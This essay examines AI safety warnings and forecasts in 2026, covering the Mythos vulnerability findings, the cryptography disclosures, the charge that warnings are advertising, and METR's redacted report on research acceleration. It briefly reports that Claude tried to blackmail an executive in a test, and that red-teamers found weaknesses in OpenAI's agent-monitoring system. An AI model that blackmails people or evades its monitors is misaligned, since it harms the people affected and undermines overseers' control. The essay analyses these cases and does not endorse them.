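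Several facts suggest the lead was months rather than years, though nobody outside the companies could observe it directly. Aisle's small models already had part of the ability in April. OpenAI offered a restricted version of GPT-5.5 for security work, and by early July observers were comparing GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with Fable 5. Repairs also started slowly. Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI said a week after the announcement that more than 99% of the model's findings were still unpatched, by design, because the partners needed time to fix them before anyone published details. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer at M&T Bank, said most institutions could not handle thousands of flaws at once and had nobody clearly responsible for doing so.

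Anthropic could have given the model to the same partners without telling the public, so not all of Glasswing's benefit came from the warning. Publicity added pressure on other companies. ING and UBS had no access to the model, but they contacted suppliers who did. McCreary reported that Microsoft, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks were issuing many more fixes in response to Mythos's findings, which protected customers who had never heard of the model.

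Publicizing that AI can find flaws in every major operating system also gives attackers more reason to try it and rival labs a reason to build such models. This effect is hard to measure because criminals and governments could see AI's coding ability improving even without Anthropic's publicity.

The best evidence would come from comparing how quickly Glasswing members and similar non-members fixed the same kinds of flaw, and how often attackers got into each. Eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, so they could serve as a rough comparison group for the American banks that did. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and both received software suppliers' fixes. On the available evidence, the warning very likely speeded up repairs, and it is plausible but unproven that this prevented attacks.

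### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and military networks with mathematical problems that outsiders can't solve in a reasonable time. Engineers have known for years that a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve some of these problems. Governments have therefore been moving to "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

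The move to new cryptography already had deadlines before AI was blamed for any problems. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 gave agencies until 2035 to finish. Their most important systems had to switch to new ways of exchanging keys by 2030 and to new digital signatures by 2031. The White House also announced a pilot project, due by the end of 2027, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

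On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical research on the mathematics behind the new standards, and said it had no practical consequences for current security systems. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. In a statement with two other agencies, the NSA said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms, and many readers could not tell whether the agencies meant the research Anthropic had just published.

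Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, backed the call the same day. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, also raised the alarm, writing on X that Cloudflare had received a briefing, that "it's a big deal", and that he couldn't yet give all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, said he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

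Bitcoin, a digital currency that relies on cryptography to prove ownership, fell about 13% on 3 December, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Other experts told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly to the new standards (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

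Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the first outside confirmation that day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had learned of the discovery through classified channels. He said it was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and was unrelated to Anthropic's published research. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

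On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the government and were withholding their methods. They also said they would move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of taking several more years as planned, and would finish the critical systems earlier.

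### What the fuller statement added

The two public messages gave almost the same assessment of the danger, and neither identified the affected algorithms, but one let readers rule out more possibilities than the other.

| | Agencies, 2 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the discovery | Unnamed American AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Kind of weakness | Unspecified | In the underlying mathematics, and always there |
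| Link to Anthropic's published research | Unclear | None |
| Post-quantum standards | Recommended | Recommended, and unaffected by the findings |
| Danger | No "immediate and widespread threat" | No immediate threat to the public |
| Bitcoin's next move | Down about 13% the next day | Up from about $41,000 on Saturday to about $47,000 on Sunday |

Bitcoin's price is consistent with the idea that vagueness made the alarm worse. It fell from close to $61,000 on 1 December to a low of about $41,000 on the day of the joint statement. By early Monday it had recovered about a third of that loss, based on the price in *Bitcoin rebounds 8.6% to $47,700, still down 21% on the week* (Ivanov, 2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, concluded that the statement had done little to stem that week's losses. The two accounts are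 compatible because the first measures from the low point and the second from the starting price.

A smaller episode had followed the same pattern the weekend before. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Bitcoin gets a respite, rallies past $60,000 as it dodges quantum threats* that rumours about Anthropic's forthcoming research pushed Bitcoin below $58,000, and that the price rose by more than 4% after the company clarified what it had found. A crash in a token linked to Trump was also worrying traders that weekend.

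Two rebounds are weak evidence, particularly because prices often recover somewhat after a steep fall regardless of announcements. Much of the selling in December was involuntary. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026) cites $1.8 billion of forced sales, which happen when the price drops and lenders sell the holdings of people who bought with borrowed money. Each sale lowers the price further and triggers others, as portfolio insurance may have done in 1987. Investors had also withdrawn a record $6.2 billion from Bitcoin funds in November, before the agencies said anything.

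A rough calculation suggests that forced selling contributed substantially to the fall in Bitcoin's price. If a coin was worth $61,000 with safe cryptography and nothing without it, a price of $41,000 would imply that investors saw a 33% chance of total loss. Few people who had read "no immediate threat" could have thought the risk was that high. The notice started or deepened the fall, but people were less frightened than the price implied.

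Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that vagueness does more serious harm, because people who don't know what is broken will try to replace everything at once. He compares this to the preparations for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that rushed changes can take important systems offline. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

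The government had a reason to say so little, since naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look. Even knowing that a weakness exists helps them, because people search harder for something they know is there, and the labs withheld their methods to limit this advantage. But many details in the joint statement, such as the denial of any link with Anthropic's published research, would have helped attackers very little. The agencies could have published them on 2 December and spared readers some confusion.

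### What would have happened without the cryptography warning

Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migrations forward by several years, but they had made the discovery themselves and would probably have hurried to protect their own systems without a public warning. Evidence of the warning's effect has to come from organisations that learned of the danger from it, such as hospitals, banks and small software companies.

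The early signs are mixed. The American standards agency NIST told organisations to speed up and said it would soon set a faster timetable for retiring the old cryptographic methods. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse said the discovery should stop people from treating it as optional. He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Much of that protection was therefore in place because of an older warning that quantum computers, once powerful enough, could break current encryption. Nobody has yet built one that can.

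The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Switching to new encryption faster won't protect the messages they have already copied, because those copies will stay in the old encryption. For messages sent after the switch, the warning could help prevent the harm it predicts, if organisations move before anyone else finds the weaknesses. Outsiders may never learn whether it did, because a spy agency that had broken a code would be unlikely to announce it.

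The warning has also hurt the labs. On 7 December, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) relayed a report that the NSA was considering sweeping limits on AI companies' use of AI in cryptography research. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the rules could require security clearances and let the agency see findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused this work. Soghoian says the NSA imposed the pause.

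If these limits last, a lab that finds the next weakness will have less reason to report it. The limits also would not apply to foreign researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI stressed in their statement that American labs are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The labs have an obvious interest in this argument, but it is hard to fault, because the mathematics is open to anyone with a capable enough model.

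### The charge that warnings are advertising

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that spread widely. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His former colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and several commentators concluded that such warnings were good for their share prices.

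This is called criti-hype, a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A person who warns that a technology could end civilisation has accepted the seller's claim that it is enormously powerful, and anyone who then argues about how to control it tends to accept the claim too. In the Jacobin article, Richard Seymour applies this to Coxon and Hubinger. He grants that they are sincere but argues that their fears still encourage investors to think AI deserves a huge share of society's resources, and justify building it by the argument that less scrupulous people would otherwise do so.

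Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an alarmist warning can also be advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails." He recalls the open letter of March 2023 in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The pause did not happen, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. Musk announced a new AI company within four months of the letter.

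This version of the charge is hard to answer because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Like Biggs's homeopaths, founders can profit from beliefs they sincerely hold. A founder who thinks AI is dangerous and transformative can raise billions of dollars, while someone who thinks it is dangerous and not very useful will struggle to found a lab.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos worked as advertising, whatever the company intended, because it made customers ask for the model and wonder whether they could legally do without it. This case is better evidence that warnings can promote a product than the flow of investment since 2023, which ChatGPT's popularity would explain on its own. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said in May that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos. Thomas Vartanian, a specialist in financial technology, suggested that banks would have to ask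 whether the law now required them to use Mythos or something like it to show that they had taken enough care. Another company, Synack, began selling a "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment".

Researchers outside the companies disagree about how much of the alarm is marketing. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes a September briefing at which Ramón López de Mántaras, a founder of Spain's Institute for Research in Artificial Intelligence, said that describing AI in human terms exaggerates its power in the eyes of investors and customers. Senén Barro saw no basis for saying that an existential risk was close, but thought AI's abilities gave good reason to worry about cybersecurity. Nuria Oliver said current systems were already dangerous because they can behave in ways nobody predicted. *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert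 as ‘clever marketing trick’* (Brennan, 2026) reports a similar dispute in Ireland over claims that AI could escape human control.

Jacobin's article also repeats the criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not support this claim for individual readers.

### The costs of warning

Defenders of the labs reply that companies don't usually advertise in ways that keep their products off the market. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview. It lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 altogether for several weeks in June, and by December it had stopped a line of research. People at the labs were also voicing these fears long before the labs had shares to sell. By Jacobin's own account, Dario Amodei made such claims before he founded Anthropic.

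Not all of these costs are evidence of sincerity. The government imposed the June directive, and nothing suggests that Anthropic expected it in April, so its cost isn't evidence of the company's motives. Anthropic did choose to hold back Mythos Preview, but that decision also had commercial benefits, since the model went to some of the largest companies in the world and scarcity made others want it.

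The cryptography disclosure is more telling, because by then both labs knew what might follow. Anthropic had seen its best models shut off and OpenAI had needed permission to release one, yet both still reported their findings privately to the government. The public first heard from the NSA, and the labs' names came out in the statement three days later. A company looking for publicity would have handled this differently. Arguably, neither lab had much choice, because hiding such a weakness would have been disastrous if it came out, but avoiding that outcome is a different motive from advertising.

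A person's motive for giving a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. Whitehouse's confirmation that the cryptographic discovery was valid would hold even if the labs had cared only about their share price, and Hubinger's estimate could be far too high even though he believes it. People who establish that a warning is good for business therefore have reason to check it more carefully, but they still have to check it.

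Several facts would help to tell a warning meant to prevent harm from one that mainly sells:

- Whether the company told the people who could fix the problem before it told the press. The labs did so with cryptography. With Mythos the partners already had access when the announcement came, but the announcement itself was a large public event.
- Whether people with no stake in the company can confirm the danger. Britain's cyber agency did this in December. Aisle's test in April partly contradicted the impression that only Anthropic's model could do such things.
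- Whether the warning is about the product's power or its defects. A claim that a model outperforms nearly all human hackers flatters its maker. Anthropic's report that Claude tried to blackmail an executive in a test is less flattering, since a customer might reasonably prefer an assistant that doesn't.
- What the company asks for. Limits that would bind its own products as tightly as everyone else's suggest concern, whereas limits that fall mainly on competitors, such as the chip controls Amodei favours, could serve either purpose.
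- Whether its private documents agree with its public ones. Internal emails, risk assessments and safety budgets would show whether staff act on the dangers their leaders describe. So might a share prospectus, where a company can face legal claims for misleading investors.
- How the company speaks when warnings hurt it. If Anthropic or OpenAI sells shares to the public, economists could run event studies on its warnings, as they have on model releases. Shares that regularly rose after a warning would support the critics. If they regularly fell and the warnings continued, it would be much harder to call them advertising.

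## What honest safety communication requires when claims have effects

A safety researcher whose warnings change how careful labs are must decide which risk her figure should describe. In the earlier accident example, she could publish 50%, the chance of an accident if nobody hears a warning, or 33%, the chance that remains after labs react to a forecast of 33%. She could also publish 100%, knowing it is false, to frighten the labs into removing the risk entirely.

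The 33% forecast would prove the most accurate, since accidents would happen about a third of the time, but it is a poor guide for anyone deciding what to do. A regulator considering a safety rule needs to know the chance of an accident with the rule and without it, and a single figure that already includes everyone's reaction doesn't show the difference. To make that forecast, the researcher would also have to predict how strongly people will react, which she is probably worse at judging than the technology.

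The 100% forecast does the most good in this example, but only while the labs believe it. Once they learn that she picks figures for their effect, they will discount her next warning even if it is true. She would also be deciding for them how to weigh an accident against the cost of preventing it. The 50% forecast avoids these problems if she says what it assumes.

### Forecasts that hide their own mistakes

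King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that self-fulfilling forecasts are dangerous because people rarely complain about a forecast that came true. They imagine two police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the predictions essentially random, but nobody knows. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime than the usual number of officers would have. The predictions seem to come true, so she trusts them more. The other captain only changes which officers patrol those places. Her predictions fail, and she starts to ask what is wrong with them.

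If a police captain sent officers away from the places where crime was predicted, few officers would be there to record any, and the captain would see less recorded crime than forecast. A self-defeating forecast therefore at least lets people see that something is wrong, whereas a self-fulfilling one produces what King and Mertens call "errors without error signals".

A lab head's boast about AI can attract the money that makes it true, and a researcher's sound warning can lead to precautions that prevent the harm. Ranking speakers by how often they were right will therefore tend to put the lab head above the researcher.

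A forecast can also be self-fulfilling just by changing how people measure the result. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who has heard that a pupil will succeed and marks her essays generously. OpenAI was in a similar position when it judged whether its own "research intern" had arrived. A multiple-choice exam leaves less room for generous marking, which is a reason to set the test when making the forecast.

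King and Mertens count a forecast as self-fulfilling if it brought about the outcome, whether or not the outcome would have happened anyway. Similarly, if a careless bonfire starts a forest fire, it caused the fire even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. By this standard, a lab whose claims start a race can't excuse itself by saying that another lab would have started one, though King and Mertens allow that the lab may deserve less blame.

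Researchers have little reason to worry about such questions. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, point out that machine-learning papers often promise benefits to society, which helps attract money and influence, and that nobody holds researchers to account if those benefits never appear. One obstacle to accountability is the belief that a researcher's job is to build models that score well, and that wider promises are somebody else's concern.

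### "If nothing is done"

In March 2020 a team led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour. The team called this condition unlikely. A week later Britain went into lockdown, and Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Critics accused him of abandoning his forecast, although the two figures were for different situations.

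Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that the Imperial model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. They accept that such influence can make a model's predictions fail, but they think it also gives a model another way to succeed, by changing the course of the epidemic.

It is reasonable to judge the decision to publish a model by its effects, but risky to judge the model itself that way. An epidemic model that exaggerated deaths tenfold might still prompt a justified lockdown, and modellers who expected credit for that would have a reason to exaggerate. It is safer to ask separately whether the estimate was right under its stated conditions and whether publishing it did good.

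A safety researcher can solve much of this problem by stating the condition her forecast depends on. "There is a 50% chance of an accident if labs carry on as they are" remains true after the labs take more care, because it covers only the case where they don't. She can add a second figure for labs that adopt a particular precaution, so that the regulator can compare the risks with and without it.

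A forecast of what will happen "if nothing is done" can be ambiguous. "Nothing" could mean no new laws, no new precautions by companies, or no change in anybody's behaviour, and these can produce very different risks. Labs already employ safety staff and react to each other's accidents, so a forecast that assumes they will stop is unrealistic. "If companies keep spending the same share of their computing power on safety" is clearer.

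People also drop the condition when they repeat a forecast, as Ferguson's critics did. Once somebody acts on a forecast, nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. The lockdown made the 510,000 figure untestable, but critics could still check the 20,000 figure. It was too low, since hospital deaths alone passed 20,000 within about a month. A speaker who forecasts the result of each likely policy therefore gives critics at least one figure to check.

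Stating the conditions a forecast depends on helps least when the forecast could start a race. "China will build superintelligence first if America does nothing" is a conditional forecast, and the condition is what would make American officials hurry. A speaker might state it honestly, with every assumption listed, and still make the world more dangerous. When deciding whether to publish a claim like this, the speaker has to consider who will act on it as well as whether it is worded honestly.

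### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

A speaker who describes the risk that would exist without precautions should expect people to remember the predicted disasters that didn't happen. If this makes them ignore later warnings, each warning reduces the speaker's credibility. Researchers have many cases in which to study whether this happens with tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

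Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in US areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After adjusting for other causes of death and injury, they expected a tornado to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries, although areas with more false alarms may also differ in ways the adjustment missed.

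Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. In an earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015), *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but their own impression of the false-alarm rate made no difference.

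Evidence from hurricanes is also somewhat reassuring. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed people in South Carolina after the state called for evacuations ahead of two hurricanes that came ashore in North Carolina instead. The false alarms had little influence on whether they chose to leave.

Casualty data are better evidence than survey answers, since people may misremember what they did or describe it too favorably. But the surveys found that residents had little idea how often local warnings were false alarms, which counts against the simplest explanation, that people keep track of false alarms and lose patience. False alarms probably do some harm, at least with tornadoes, but nobody has shown how.

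The form of a warning also matters. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a program that sometimes raised false alarms. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. Unlike a yes-or-no warning, a 30% forecast doesn't look wrong when the danger fails to arrive.

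Weather forecasters issue warnings often, and residents usually know within the hour whether a tornado came. Warnings about AI are rarer and may take years to resolve. They also come from many speakers, so one person's exaggeration can make the others less credible. Even a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate could look foolish, because if she gives each of ten unrelated dangers a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none of them will happen.

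### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Some speakers have good evidence for a warning but think that publishing the evidence would be dangerous. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

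METR's staff had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

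Readers who want to know how fast Anthropic is moving have several figures to choose from, and each measures something different.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| "Not yet" 2 times | Anthropic's public statement in August on how much AI had sped up its research |
| 1.97 times | The acceleration METR calculated from one indicator in the private version of the August report |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with its earlier growth |
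| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other reasonable assumptions |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with every developer's models included |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| About 12 times | How much faster staff felt the best internal model made their own work |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The public benchmark data alone would not justify much confidence in a doubling, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. METR based its confidence partly on evidence that readers can't see.

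Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If better methods account for most recent progress, as Jared Kaplan says, details of those methods would help rivals. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the details had commercial value and could help rivals speed up their own research. Secrecy therefore serves both the company's business and its stated safety concern, and the people who have seen the evidence can't tell outsiders which reason explains which redaction.

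The redactions also can't stop the conclusion from having effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's report moved many people's forecasts earlier. On his reading, a simple extrapolation implies that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. A rival lab that believes this has a reason to hurry even if it learns nothing about Anthropic's methods. The cryptography disclosures raised a similar problem, because knowing that a weakness exists could help attackers. Meanwhile, readers can't see METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the process down, because Anthropic redacted it.

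Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competing labs rarely share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications. Scientists outside the companies could be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less from speed than employees do, so they might weigh risk against speed differently. And if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did a good job or was too friendly to the company. Cotra was giving her own views, not METR's.

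Her last argument applies to METR's assessment. METR publishes enough about its methods for readers to judge the benchmark analysis, but readers have to trust METR on the rest. Her argument that labs learn from each other's publications also partly supports Anthropic, since a lab that can copy a safety technique from a report can copy a training technique too.

Some people could see the evidence without it being made public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that Congress should want to read the full report. A second evaluator could check METR's reasoning in confidence. Anthropic could also set a date for publishing each redacted passage, since a research method loses its commercial value once competitors have found it. The public still couldn't judge the evidence now, but Anthropic and METR would no longer be the only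 ones who could.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside reviewers' access to Anthropic has improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto that review. It made no redactions, but the reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from. Under the newer terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR may tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

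METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence of its independence. In May METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and crude questions. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment and, according to METR's *Updates*, recently raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources.

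Outside review still depends on the company's goodwill. Partway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. That division would have been good evidence of whether the company acts on its own warnings. METR also disclosed that one of its staff had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

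OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will each study an agreed subject and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Outsiders can find faults this way. Earlier in the year, two people from METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not checked this.

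### Laws on misleading claims

Evaluators can embarrass a company for misleading claims, but only a court or regulator can punish it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. This covers overstating the risk as well as understating it. The law exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong should not break the law.

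The fine under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. The law's rule on redactions may matter more. A company that removes passages from the safety documents SB 53 requires must describe and justify the removal as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. METR's assessment is not one of those documents, but the same rule would be appropriate for it.

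The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Its authority over deceptive practices is meant to protect consumers, so the agency can act more easily against a false promise about a product than against a vague forecast about the future of AI. A subpoena can also uncover internal documents, which would show whether a company's private estimates match its public ones.

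Anthropic's planned share sale is subject to stricter rules. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, falls under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over false statements or important omissions in such a document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the 2015 Omnicare case, the Supreme Court ruled that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion.

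Securities law, however, protects people who lose money on shares, not people whom AI might harm. It may also encourage bland disclosures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Anthropic's lawyers had much more reason to list risks to the business than to dwell on risks to humanity.

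### The threshold Anthropic expected to cross

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. The company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also said the speed-up might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

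The public wording may have been literally defensible. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed for October, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. But a reader who saw "not yet" would probably have thought the line was still far off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra went further in November and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

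On 10 November, in an amended share filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A policy that required proof would trigger its precautions too late. By admitting that its judgement is a forecast, the company also lets readers weigh it as one.

The same wording lets Anthropic avoid the disputed question of what its models were already doing. Its forecast is also partly about its own behaviour. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan. An investor who reads that Anthropic expects a dramatic acceleration has a reason to buy shares, and the money would help pay for the acceleration. If the acceleration happens, Anthropic will look prescient, and nobody will know how much the share sale contributed. If Anthropic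 instead slows down because it crossed the threshold, the forecast may fail for a good reason. Readers could tell these outcomes apart only if Anthropic published what it did differently after 10 November.

### Four practices and the objections to them

A speaker can name the test that would show whether her claim is right, and the conditions under which she expects it to hold. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) said in advance which result should change people's minds. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress if AI came to outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their median estimates were 20.5% and 18%, respectively. Both groups said they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long tasks, because many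 already expected that by 2027.

The objection is that labs will train for any test that matters. An evaluator can reduce this by describing the kind of task and publishing the scoring rule, but keeping the tasks private. Keeping them private makes the test harder for outsiders to check, so at least one other evaluator should see the tasks.

Giving a range shows readers how uncertain the speaker is, but many officials fear that this reduces trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of numbers.

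A wide range can protect a speaker from ever being wrong. METR's statement that "1.3 or 3 would not surprise us" covers everything from a mild change to a dramatic one, and has no probability attached. METR's 95% interval for the benchmark index does have a probability, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or assumptions. A speaker who gives a range should therefore say how likely the truth is to fall inside it and which sources of error it leaves out.

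Anthropic could have improved its August statement by separating observation from forecast. It could have said that its best estimate of the present speed-up was just under 2, that the speed-up might already be higher, and that it expected more from its next models. The two are hard to separate because nobody observes a speed-up directly. It is a comparison of actual progress with an estimate of what people would have achieved without AI. Even so, readers can check a benchmark score or a count of completed tasks, and they should know which claims are measurements and which are estimates.

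A public record of past predictions lets people see who has been right, and the AAAI survey found support for one among researchers. Some people already keep their own, as Cotra did when she wrote that her January forecasts had been too cautious. Others assess companies' predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described what Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" would require and put its chance of coming true by early 2027 at about 6%. It also gave the company credit for making a prediction at all, which matters because people will make vaguer predictions if the record only embarrasses them.

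King and Mertens's argument is the most serious objection to such records, since a plain list of hits and misses counts a self-fulfilling boast as a hit and a warning that prevented harm as a miss. A useful entry would also list the conditions the speaker stated and what people did in response. The entry for Anthropic's April warning about Mythos would include how fast Project Glasswing's members repaired their software compared with similar organisations outside the programme.
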